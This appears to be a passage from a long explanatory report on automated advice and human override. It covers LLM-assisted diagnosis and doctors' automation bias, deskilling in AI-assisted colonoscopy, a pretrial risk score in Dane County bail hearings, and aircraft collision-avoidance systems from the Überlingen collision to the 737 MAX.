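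Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups received sound recommendations on three cases, so the loss on the three cases with flawed recommendations was probably about twice as large. Part of the gap reflects help that the comparison group got from correct advice, so the trial cannot show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

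Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal and a score based on the average of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

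Having other models check a recommendation takes few resources and is worth trying, but it may work less well outside the experiment. Other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher has added, but are less likely to detect one that arose naturally if they share the training data or misconception that caused it.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when an AI gave a convincing rationale for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students given the same task deferred more to the AI. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations reduced accuracy among 111 students, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. Experience seems to protect against bad AI advice, although it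 did not fully protect the trained doctors in Pakistan.

### Why a helpful tool can still do harm

A model's natural errors can also mislead doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical texts. Forty-six doctors made 736 decisions, first alone and then with the chance to revise after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

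The citations had a mixed effect. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 where they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions in the first group may have been harder, but a doctor who checks the sources can still end up more confident in a mistake.

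Accuracy improved overall largely because the tool gave good advice to doctors who were wrong in 171 decisions, and bad advice to doctors who were right in only 48. Doctors accepted the good advice 64% of the time and the bad advice 35% of the time. The table applies these rates to other situations, assuming that the doctor's and the tool's errors are independent.

| Doctor alone | Tool alone | Wrong answers corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers lost per 1,000 cases | Net change |
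|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right | 90% right | 174 | 25 | +149 |
| 97% right | 90% right | 17 | 34 | −17 |
| 70% right | 50% right | 96 | 124 | −28 |

The second row could describe a specialist handling familiar cases. She makes few mistakes for the tool to correct and gives many right answers that its bad advice could change. Real specialists may resist bad advice better than the table assumes. The third row could describe patients with an unusual disease that the model handles poorly. If these patients make up a small part of a clinic's work, the clinic's average can improve while their care gets worse.

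### Losing the skill to catch errors

A clinician can defend a right answer only if she would have reached it without the software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether regular use of AI weakens this ability in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

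The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they had the software. After they got it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without it. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before they had it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

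Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre after the launch. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

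Whether the doctor has formed a habit or lost a skill matters less to a patient examined while the software is off, but it affects the remedy, because she can change a habit faster than she can relearn a skill.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a study at a different centre by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Unassisted detection did not fall, and it rose among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. That study was also observational, and its team included developers of the software. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. The evidence so far justifies checking for lost skill but does not establish that AI causes it.

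Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that when software takes over one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts, and that this is not necessarily harmful. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate monitoring of results with and without it.

Separate monitoring is useful because assisted results can hide a loss of skill. Suppose software misses 10% of growths and a doctor finds 70% of those, so together they miss 3%. If her skill falls by a fifth, roughly the relative decline in Poland, she finds 56% of them and the pair misses 4.4%. The risk of a missed growth rises by nearly half, but the pair's detection rate falls only from 97% to 95.6%, a change a clinic could easily overlook.

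In Nairobi, officers' unassisted first attempts seemed to improve. Among those with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the model's first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. The officers with AI Consult may have become better clinicians or learned to write notes that the model doesn't flag, but nobody tested this by switching the tool off. The results may differ from Poland's partly because AI Consult comments after an officer has settled on an answer, whereas the colonoscopy software points out growths while the doctor is still searching.

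### A model that interviews the patient first

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google researchers tested g-AMIE, a system that interviews the patient but is supposed to withhold individual medical advice. It then drafts notes, possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. A physician later reviews these drafts and decides what to approve. This reverses the roles at Penda, where the officer gathers the facts and the model checks her work.

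In 60 simulated cases, g-AMIE withheld individual advice 90.0% of the time. It produced more accurate diagnoses and plans than a group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But both groups had to follow the same procedure as g-AMIE, interviewing patients without advising them and leaving the decision to someone else, so the results do not show that g-AMIE would do better than a physician working normally.

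A reviewing physician can catch some of a model's fabrications. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of Google's AMIE system, cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, and doctors who worked with the system usually identified them. Omissions are harder to catch. g-AMIE scored 64.2% on eliciting the symptoms that signal danger, which was better than the human groups' 40.0% and 51.7% but far from complete. A physician who later reads the notes cannot know about a symptom the model never asked about unless she contacts the patient.

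## Bail hearings where a risk score advises and the judge decides

Judges at bail hearings receive a recommendation from software and can reject it. The hearing is soon after an arrest, before anyone has proved the charge. In most American courts, the judge can release the person on a promise to return, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, or demand cash bail, a sum the person must deposit to leave jail. People who cannot pay usually stay in jail. The judge must weigh the risk that a released person will miss court or commit a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who would have done neither.

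### From nine factors to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that scientists developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the tool, explains in *How the PSA Works* how nine factors produce three predictions. The table combines two of those factors, earlier misdemeanour convictions and earlier felony convictions.

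| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | | Yes | Only if 20 or younger and accused of violence |
| Current violent offence | | | Yes |
| Another charge pending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court longer ago | Yes | | |
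| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | | Yes | |

Each factor adds a set number of points, and neither race nor sex is a factor. The totals for missed court dates and new arrests become scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6, and the total for violent arrests becomes a flag that is on or off.

Each jurisdiction draws up a grid that, according to APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix*, matches the two scores to a presumptive level of release. The scores themselves contain no recommendation, so the officials who write the grid decide, before any hearing, how much risk justifies cash bail.

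Pretrial risk tools predict only moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six such tools, including the PSA. When one person went on to offend or miss court and another did not, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Google's mammography system was right 98% of the time on the equivalent test in London.

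### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the court commissioner a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not steer a defendant into either group. Court commissioners are judicial officers who run first hearings, though most papers on the trial call them judges. In both groups, they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and years in the area.

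The PSA changed some bail decisions but did not significantly change any measured outcome. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond (release on a promise to return, without payment) when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Of all defendants in the PSA group, 28% had a new offence recorded before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

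One explanation Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer is that the scores did not distinguish well between defendants, since those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that share holds among defendants with a score of 5, moving 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent fewer than one offence per 100 defendants. The trial would have been very unlikely to detect an effect that small.

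Changing the information a commissioner sees may be too small a reform. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA and other policy changes in 2014, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. That result reflects all the changes together, so it doesn't show what the PSA contributed. In January 2020, before it had its own results, Dane County began providing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

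An interim analysis of 1,891 defendants by Imai and colleagues suggested that the PSA may affect women and men differently. The shares below are calculated from their published counts.

| Defendants | Given cash bail without the PSA | Given cash bail with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 of 196 (21%) | 33 of 204 (16%) |
| Men | 197 of 747 (26%) | 210 of 744 (28%) |
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) |
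| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) |

The gap between men and women grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. Imai and colleagues estimated that commissioners given the PSA became more lenient towards women at every level of risk, which suggests that the PSA did not help them tell risky women from safe ones. The researchers called this evidence suggestive, and the raw changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. They found no clear effect on racial differences among men.

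### The outcome nobody observes

In 2018 the Dane County commissioner Brian Asmus set bail terms for a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before, a case Asmus described as a "close call". The PSA recommendation was a signature bond without conditions, and Asmus followed it. PBS Wisconsin reports that the man came to court two months later with no new offences, but failed to return that October as he had promised. If Asmus had demanded cash bail instead, nobody could have known what the man would have done without it. Every study of bail has this problem, because researchers can see how people behave after release but not how people in jail would have behaved outside.

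*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem, using the same 1,891 cases. It counts a signature bond as a mistake if the person then offends, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have offended on a signature bond. The interim counts show which of these mistakes can be observed.

| Decision and later behaviour | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
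|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence (mistake) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new offence (correct) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail (correct or mistaken, nobody knows) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Because chance formed the groups, both should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, correctly, or cash bail, unnecessarily. It follows that

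*unnecessary cash bail with the PSA* − *unnecessary cash bail without it* = *correct signature bonds without the PSA* − *correct signature bonds with it*,

where each term is a share of all cases in its group. Everything on the right is observable. Correct signature bonds rose by 0.7 percentage points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points, even though nobody knows its level in either group. Mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.1 points. Total mistakes therefore fell by a little under 2 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined method, and they too found no significant change. A moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

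Comparing the commissioners with the PSA alone is harder because the PSA alone did not decide any case. When the commissioner and the recommendation agree, they are right or wrong together, so these cases do not affect the comparison. When the recommendation is cash bail and the commissioner grants a signature bond, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. When the recommendation is a signature bond and the commissioner demands cash bail, no one can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers can calculate the result twice, assuming first that all these people would have offended and then that none would, and the true result must lie between the two.

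Randomisation narrows this range because what researchers learn from one group also applies to the other. Commissioners who did not see the PSA left 9.4% of cases in the gap, compared with 7.4% for those who did.

The range can be narrow enough to settle part of the question. According to the 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, commissioners who did not have the PSA granted signature bonds to 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. If the 195 offended at the same 30% rate as everyone on a signature bond, following the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 137 of them. Even if none of the 89 would have offended, the PSA alone would then have produced 48 more unnecessary cash bail orders than the commissioners did.

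The estimates show that relying on the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than commissioners imposed, whether or not they saw the PSA. It was unclear whether it would have led to more or fewer mistaken signature bonds.

Whether the PSA alone is worse overall depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. For new offences of any kind, the data favour the commissioner working without the PSA only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as an offence by someone on a signature bond, so the comparison is inconclusive when the two count equally. For violent offences, which few defendants commit, the threshold is 0.35. The data did not favour the PSA alone at any weight tested.

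Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners. Newer models may weigh those inputs better, but they would still lack what a commissioner learns from the police account or the defence lawyer.

These comparisons use only about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers acknowledge a weakness in their definition of a mistake. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if they would also offend on cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes considering how people would behave under both decisions. This separates people whom bail would stop from offending, people it would not affect and people it would push into offending. If only 5% of defendants respond to bail, most of the cash bail counted as correct in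 Dane County did not prevent an offence.

### Rules that reserve the decision for a judge

Formally, judges have full authority over release. APPR states that they always make the final decision, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners need not follow the PSA.

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerns sentencing rather than bail. Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the trial judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry warnings, for example that the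 scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.

Loomis lost his appeal, partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Nobody can check that statement in a single case, but a randomised trial can test whether scores influence decisions across many cases. In one such trial in Dane County, commissioners who saw a new-arrest score of 5 demanded cash bail more often. Requiring judges to give independent reasons cannot prevent this influence, because a judge can nearly always find other reasons in the file.

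A 2025 Virginia law also requires a human decision-maker for pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and allows legal challenges to an AI tool's recommendation. In the same year, California's Judicial Council told courts that permit generative AI to adopt policies on its use, covering matters such as confidentiality and accuracy checks. The California rule applies to software that generates text or other content, so it would not cover a points table like the PSA. None of these rules requires a court to check whether its judges' overrides improve on the recommendations.

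### Whether overrides improve on the score

The main argument for letting judges override a score is that they have information it leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions, and a judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, ε). *U* is useful information outside the record, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise from things like tiredness or a defendant's manner. Even a judge with valuable information can predict worse than the tool if noise, or inconsistent use of the recorded facts, reduces accuracy more than the information improves it.

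*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that a machine-learning program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Because it is impossible to observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate those outcomes. However, their program was more sophisticated than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and the gains come from a simulation in which judges follow the program.

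Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real overrides of a pretrial algorithm and found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to striking events. These findings give some support both to allowing overrides and to limiting them, but a rule that gives every judge the same power to override does not distinguish between the two groups of judges.

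In Dane County, commissioners who saw the PSA rejected 162 of 335 recommendations for cash bail, or 48%, but only 70 of 613 for a signature bond. They clearly could overrule the recommendations, and they mostly did so to be more lenient. Judges in a similar trial in four Utah counties were mostly harsher than the recommendations. Imai and colleagues report that in 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, the judge demanded cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release without it. When judges saw the PSA, the figure was 46.1%. If the recommendations had been binding, there would have been more cash bail in Dane County and much less in the Utah counties.

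The Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing, so they had less private information. Among defendants whose judges did not see the PSA, those given cash bail against its recommendation had a rearrest rate of 14.0%, compared with 17.4% for those released against its recommendation. This suggests the PSA ranked the disputed defendants better than the judges did, although time in jail may have prevented some offences in the cash bail group. When judges saw the PSA, the two rates were closer, at 14.8% and 15.9%.

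Kentucky tried to give risk scores more force with a 2011 law that required judges to consider a score, from an older tool than the PSA, and made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that the law markedly changed how judges set bail but produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

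Alex Albright's 2019 study of the same law found that judges in whiter counties adopted the default more readily, which can widen a statewide racial gap even if each judge treats all defendants alike. Those judges may have had more room to change, because rural defendants had been about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained before the law, according to Stevenson, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). But Albright also found that individual judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Private information might justify some of these departures, but an outsider can hardly check that from a brief written reason.

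Judges sometimes override a risk score to act on a value rather than to make a better prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of risk scores at sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. Youth makes reoffending more likely, but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy. That is a sound reason to depart from a risk score when setting a punishment, but it carries less weight at a bail hearing, where the defendant has not been convicted and should not be punished.

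Judges also get lopsided feedback on their overrides. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation may later see that person back in court on a new charge, but a judge who jails someone unnecessarily never finds out, because neither judges nor researchers can observe what that person would have done if released. Experience alone may therefore make judges too cautious. A court could partly correct this by regularly showing each judge what happened to everyone they released against a recommendation of cash bail, including those who came back to court without a new offence.

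## Aircraft collision warnings that outrank the air traffic controller

Pilots on a collision course have well under a minute to react, and aviation rules now direct them to follow an onboard computer even if an air traffic controller orders the opposite. On 1 July 2002, when the rules were less clear, two aircraft collided over southern Germany because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed the computer.

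### The collision at Überlingen

A Russian Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. Both aircraft had TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if there is a risk of collision, issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend.

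*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the night from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode, which disabled a visual alert that would have shown him the conflict two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also turned off the main telephone system. At 21:33:24 a controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring Zurich, but could not get through. The Zurich controller had to act by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft properly separated. He was busy with a delayed Airbus and did not act until a minute later.

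| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:00 | Crew begin discussing an aircraft on their TCAS display | |
| 21:34:30 | | Copilot leaves his seat for the lavatory |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Controller gives no instruction |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; captain complies about two seconds later |
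| 21:34:59 | Copilot: "It says climb." Instructor in command: "He is guiding us down." | Descending |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | Crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot objects again | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

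The controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, thought he had solved the problem, and turned to the Airbus, which was calling on another frequency. That call drowned out the Boeing crew's report. The Tupolev and the Boeing collided, and all 71 people on board died.

Following either the controller or TCAS alone would have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet when the aircraft collided, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had instead followed TCAS at the vertical rate used in its calculations, they would have passed roughly 1,400 feet apart.

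The instructor's choice seemed more reasonable in the cockpit than it does in hindsight. The plane had already begun to descend when the advisory came, and the controller sounded urgent. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory, but another called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions. International rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The crew had learned about TCAS in a classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator. The instructor may not have known that the Boeing would probably receive the opposite advisory. The copilot who objected had no official duties on that flight.

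### How two computers choose opposite directions

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are the devices that also answer air traffic radar. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude. The US regulator, the FAA (Federal Aviation Administration), explains in its 2011 guide to the system that alerts depend mainly on time, which TCAS estimates as

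*seconds to closest approach* = 3,600 × *distance in nautical miles* ÷ *closing speed in knots*.

Two jets 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, much like those at Überlingen, would meet in 35 seconds. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS announces traffic at 48 seconds and issues an advisory at 35, if the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be. TCAS also uses fixed minimum distances, because the time formula would trigger an alert too late for aircraft that converge very slowly.

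TCAS chooses a direction by projecting the results of a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. It generally picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft, and avoids sending one through the other's altitude if possible. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its advisory was to descend.

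If both aircraft have TCAS, the first computer to choose a direction sends a message that prevents the other from choosing the same one. If both choose the same direction simultaneously, the computer with the higher transponder address switches. The computers repeat these messages every second until the danger has passed.

The exchange between the two aircraft's computers guarantees that the crews receive opposite advisories, but neither computer can make a crew comply. The controller has no part in the exchange. Once the Tupolev descended, it became dangerous for the Boeing's crew to follow their advisory to descend, and following the second one, to descend faster, reduced the vertical gap further.

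In 2002, TCAS could reverse an advisory, but only after the aircraft had moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so neither computer reversed its advisory. A pilot had also manoeuvred against an advisory in a near-collision over Japan in 2001. Engineers responded to both events by adding logic to version 7.1, approved in 2008, that recognises when two aircraft are climbing or descending together and can reverse the advisories.

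### Follow the advisory, with exceptions

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow advisories whatever the controller says. The FAA gives pilots the same guidance, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, now agrees, as a pilot notes in Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. A controller who learns that a crew is following an advisory must not give contrary instructions, and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until it returns to its assigned altitude or normal separation is otherwise restored.

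Under the American guidance, pilots may decline an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, for example by taking them towards high ground, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. A crew that declines takes responsibility for avoiding the collision, and must still not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Warnings about terrain or sudden wind changes take priority over TCAS, which issues no advisories below about 1,000 feet.

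The pilot therefore keeps formal authority over the aircraft but has much less discretion. BFU accepted that the final decision should in principle belong to the pilot, but said the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

A rule that crews must always obey the controller would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, so the need for agreement does not by itself explain why TCAS should prevail. Better reasons are that TCAS receives fresher data than a controller's radar screen and can coordinate two aircraft at once, while a controller must address them in turn. It also issues advisories only when normal separation has failed or is about to. Following an unnecessary advisory causes little disruption, since the detour is typically no more than 300 to 500 feet. The FAA cites a safety study in which TCAS caused some near-collisions, but the total number was less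 than a tenth of what it would have been without the system.

Pilots don't always follow such a rule. With an earlier version of TCAS, pilots ignored most initial advisories that told them to climb while they were descending, or to descend while they were climbing. Engineers changed the software to issue fewer of these advisories. Some pilots also responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly, so version 7.1 uses "level off, level off" instead.

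### ACAS X and a table of costs

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a long set of rules and exceptions. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory instead specified how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, then had a computer calculate in advance the best advisory for each situation.

The method is called dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost is very high if the aircraft collide and zero if they don't, and works backwards one step at a time. Let *V*(*s*, *t*) be the lowest expected cost in situation *s* with *t* steps left. Then

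*V*(*s*, *t*) = the minimum, over all advisories *a*, of *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′, *t* − 1).

Here *c* is the immediate penalty for an advisory, such as the disruption of an unnecessary climb, and *P* is the probability that the situation becomes *s*′ one step later. The situation includes the two aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds and any advisory already in force.

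A made-up example with two steps shows the calculation. A collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 10. Fifteen seconds before closest approach, the other aircraft will either have turned away, which adds no penalty, or still be on a collision course. In the second case, an advisory leaves a 1% chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 10 + 100 = 110. Giving no advisory leaves a 20% chance, for an expected penalty of 2,000, so the advisory is the better choice.

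Earlier, at 30 seconds, an advisory leaves only a 0.1% chance of collision, so its total penalty is 10 + 10 = 20. The penalty for waiting is 110 multiplied by the chance that the other aircraft stays on course. If that chance is 10%, the penalty for waiting is 11 and silence is better. If it is 50%, the penalty is 55 and the system should issue the advisory immediately. The advisory becomes the better choice when the chance rises above 18%.

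The real calculation covers millions of situations and stores the resulting penalties in a table. In flight, the computer estimates the current situation, allowing for uncertain measurements, and looks up the advisory with the lowest penalty. Because the table doesn't change in flight, engineers can test it against huge numbers of simulated encounters before anyone flies with it. In such simulations, ACAS X had a lower collision risk and gave fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. ACAS X includes versions for airliners, drones, and special operations such as close parallel approaches.

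People have to choose the penalties in ACAS X, as they do for a missed cancer in breast screening. Doubling the penalty for an advisory in the example would make the system wait longer before issuing one. ACAS X can also allow for pilots who respond late, but the airliner version still depends on a crew to follow its advice unless the autopilot does.

### Software that flies the manoeuvre

The FAA guide tells pilots to disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand. Since 2009, starting with the A380, Airbus has offered an alternative: if the autopilot is on when an advisory arrives, it flies the climb or descent itself, and the pilots can take over at any time. The crew's role changes from carrying out the advisory to vetoing it, which is roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

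This removes delays and clumsy responses, but it might not have saved the aircraft at Überlingen. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second the advisory arrived, because they had already decided to descend.

Automatic action is easier to justify when the pilot may be unable to respond. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns or lose track of which way is up, and a spoken warning then does little good. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the pilot hasn't acted by about the last moment when recovery is possible, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

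During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student lost consciousness in a turn and his jet dived at the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In some of those cases a conscious pilot might have recovered in time without it, but an unconscious one almost certainly would not have.

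Pilots can override Auto GCAS or turn it off. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. If the system pulled up during deliberate low flying, pilots would soon switch it off and lose its protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave software similar power over the 737 MAX with far weaker safeguards. When the aircraft's nose was too high, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) adjusted the horizontal tail to push it down. This was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

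On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS shortly after a Lion Air flight left Jakarta. The captain countered it with the trim switches on his control column, but MCAS paused for a few seconds and then pushed the nose down again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. It had assumed a crew would quickly recognise the fault as a familiar type of trim failure and cut power to the tail motor. A different crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and had landed safely.

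By the time an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX suffered a similar fault on 10 March 2019, pilots had been told to cut power to the electric trim, and this crew did so. But the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing redesigned the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and weakly enough that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column.

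### When software should act first

The right to override an automated system does not explain why some cases end well and others badly. The Tupolev's crew used that right to reject correct advice. The 737 MAX crews needed to override a faulty system, but one crew did not know what it had to override and the other could not make the override work.

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the redesign |
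|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Other aircraft's replies and own altitude | Terrain map and own flight path | One angle sensor |
| Effect of a false alarm | A detour of a few hundred feet | A sudden pull-up | A dive, possibly near the ground |
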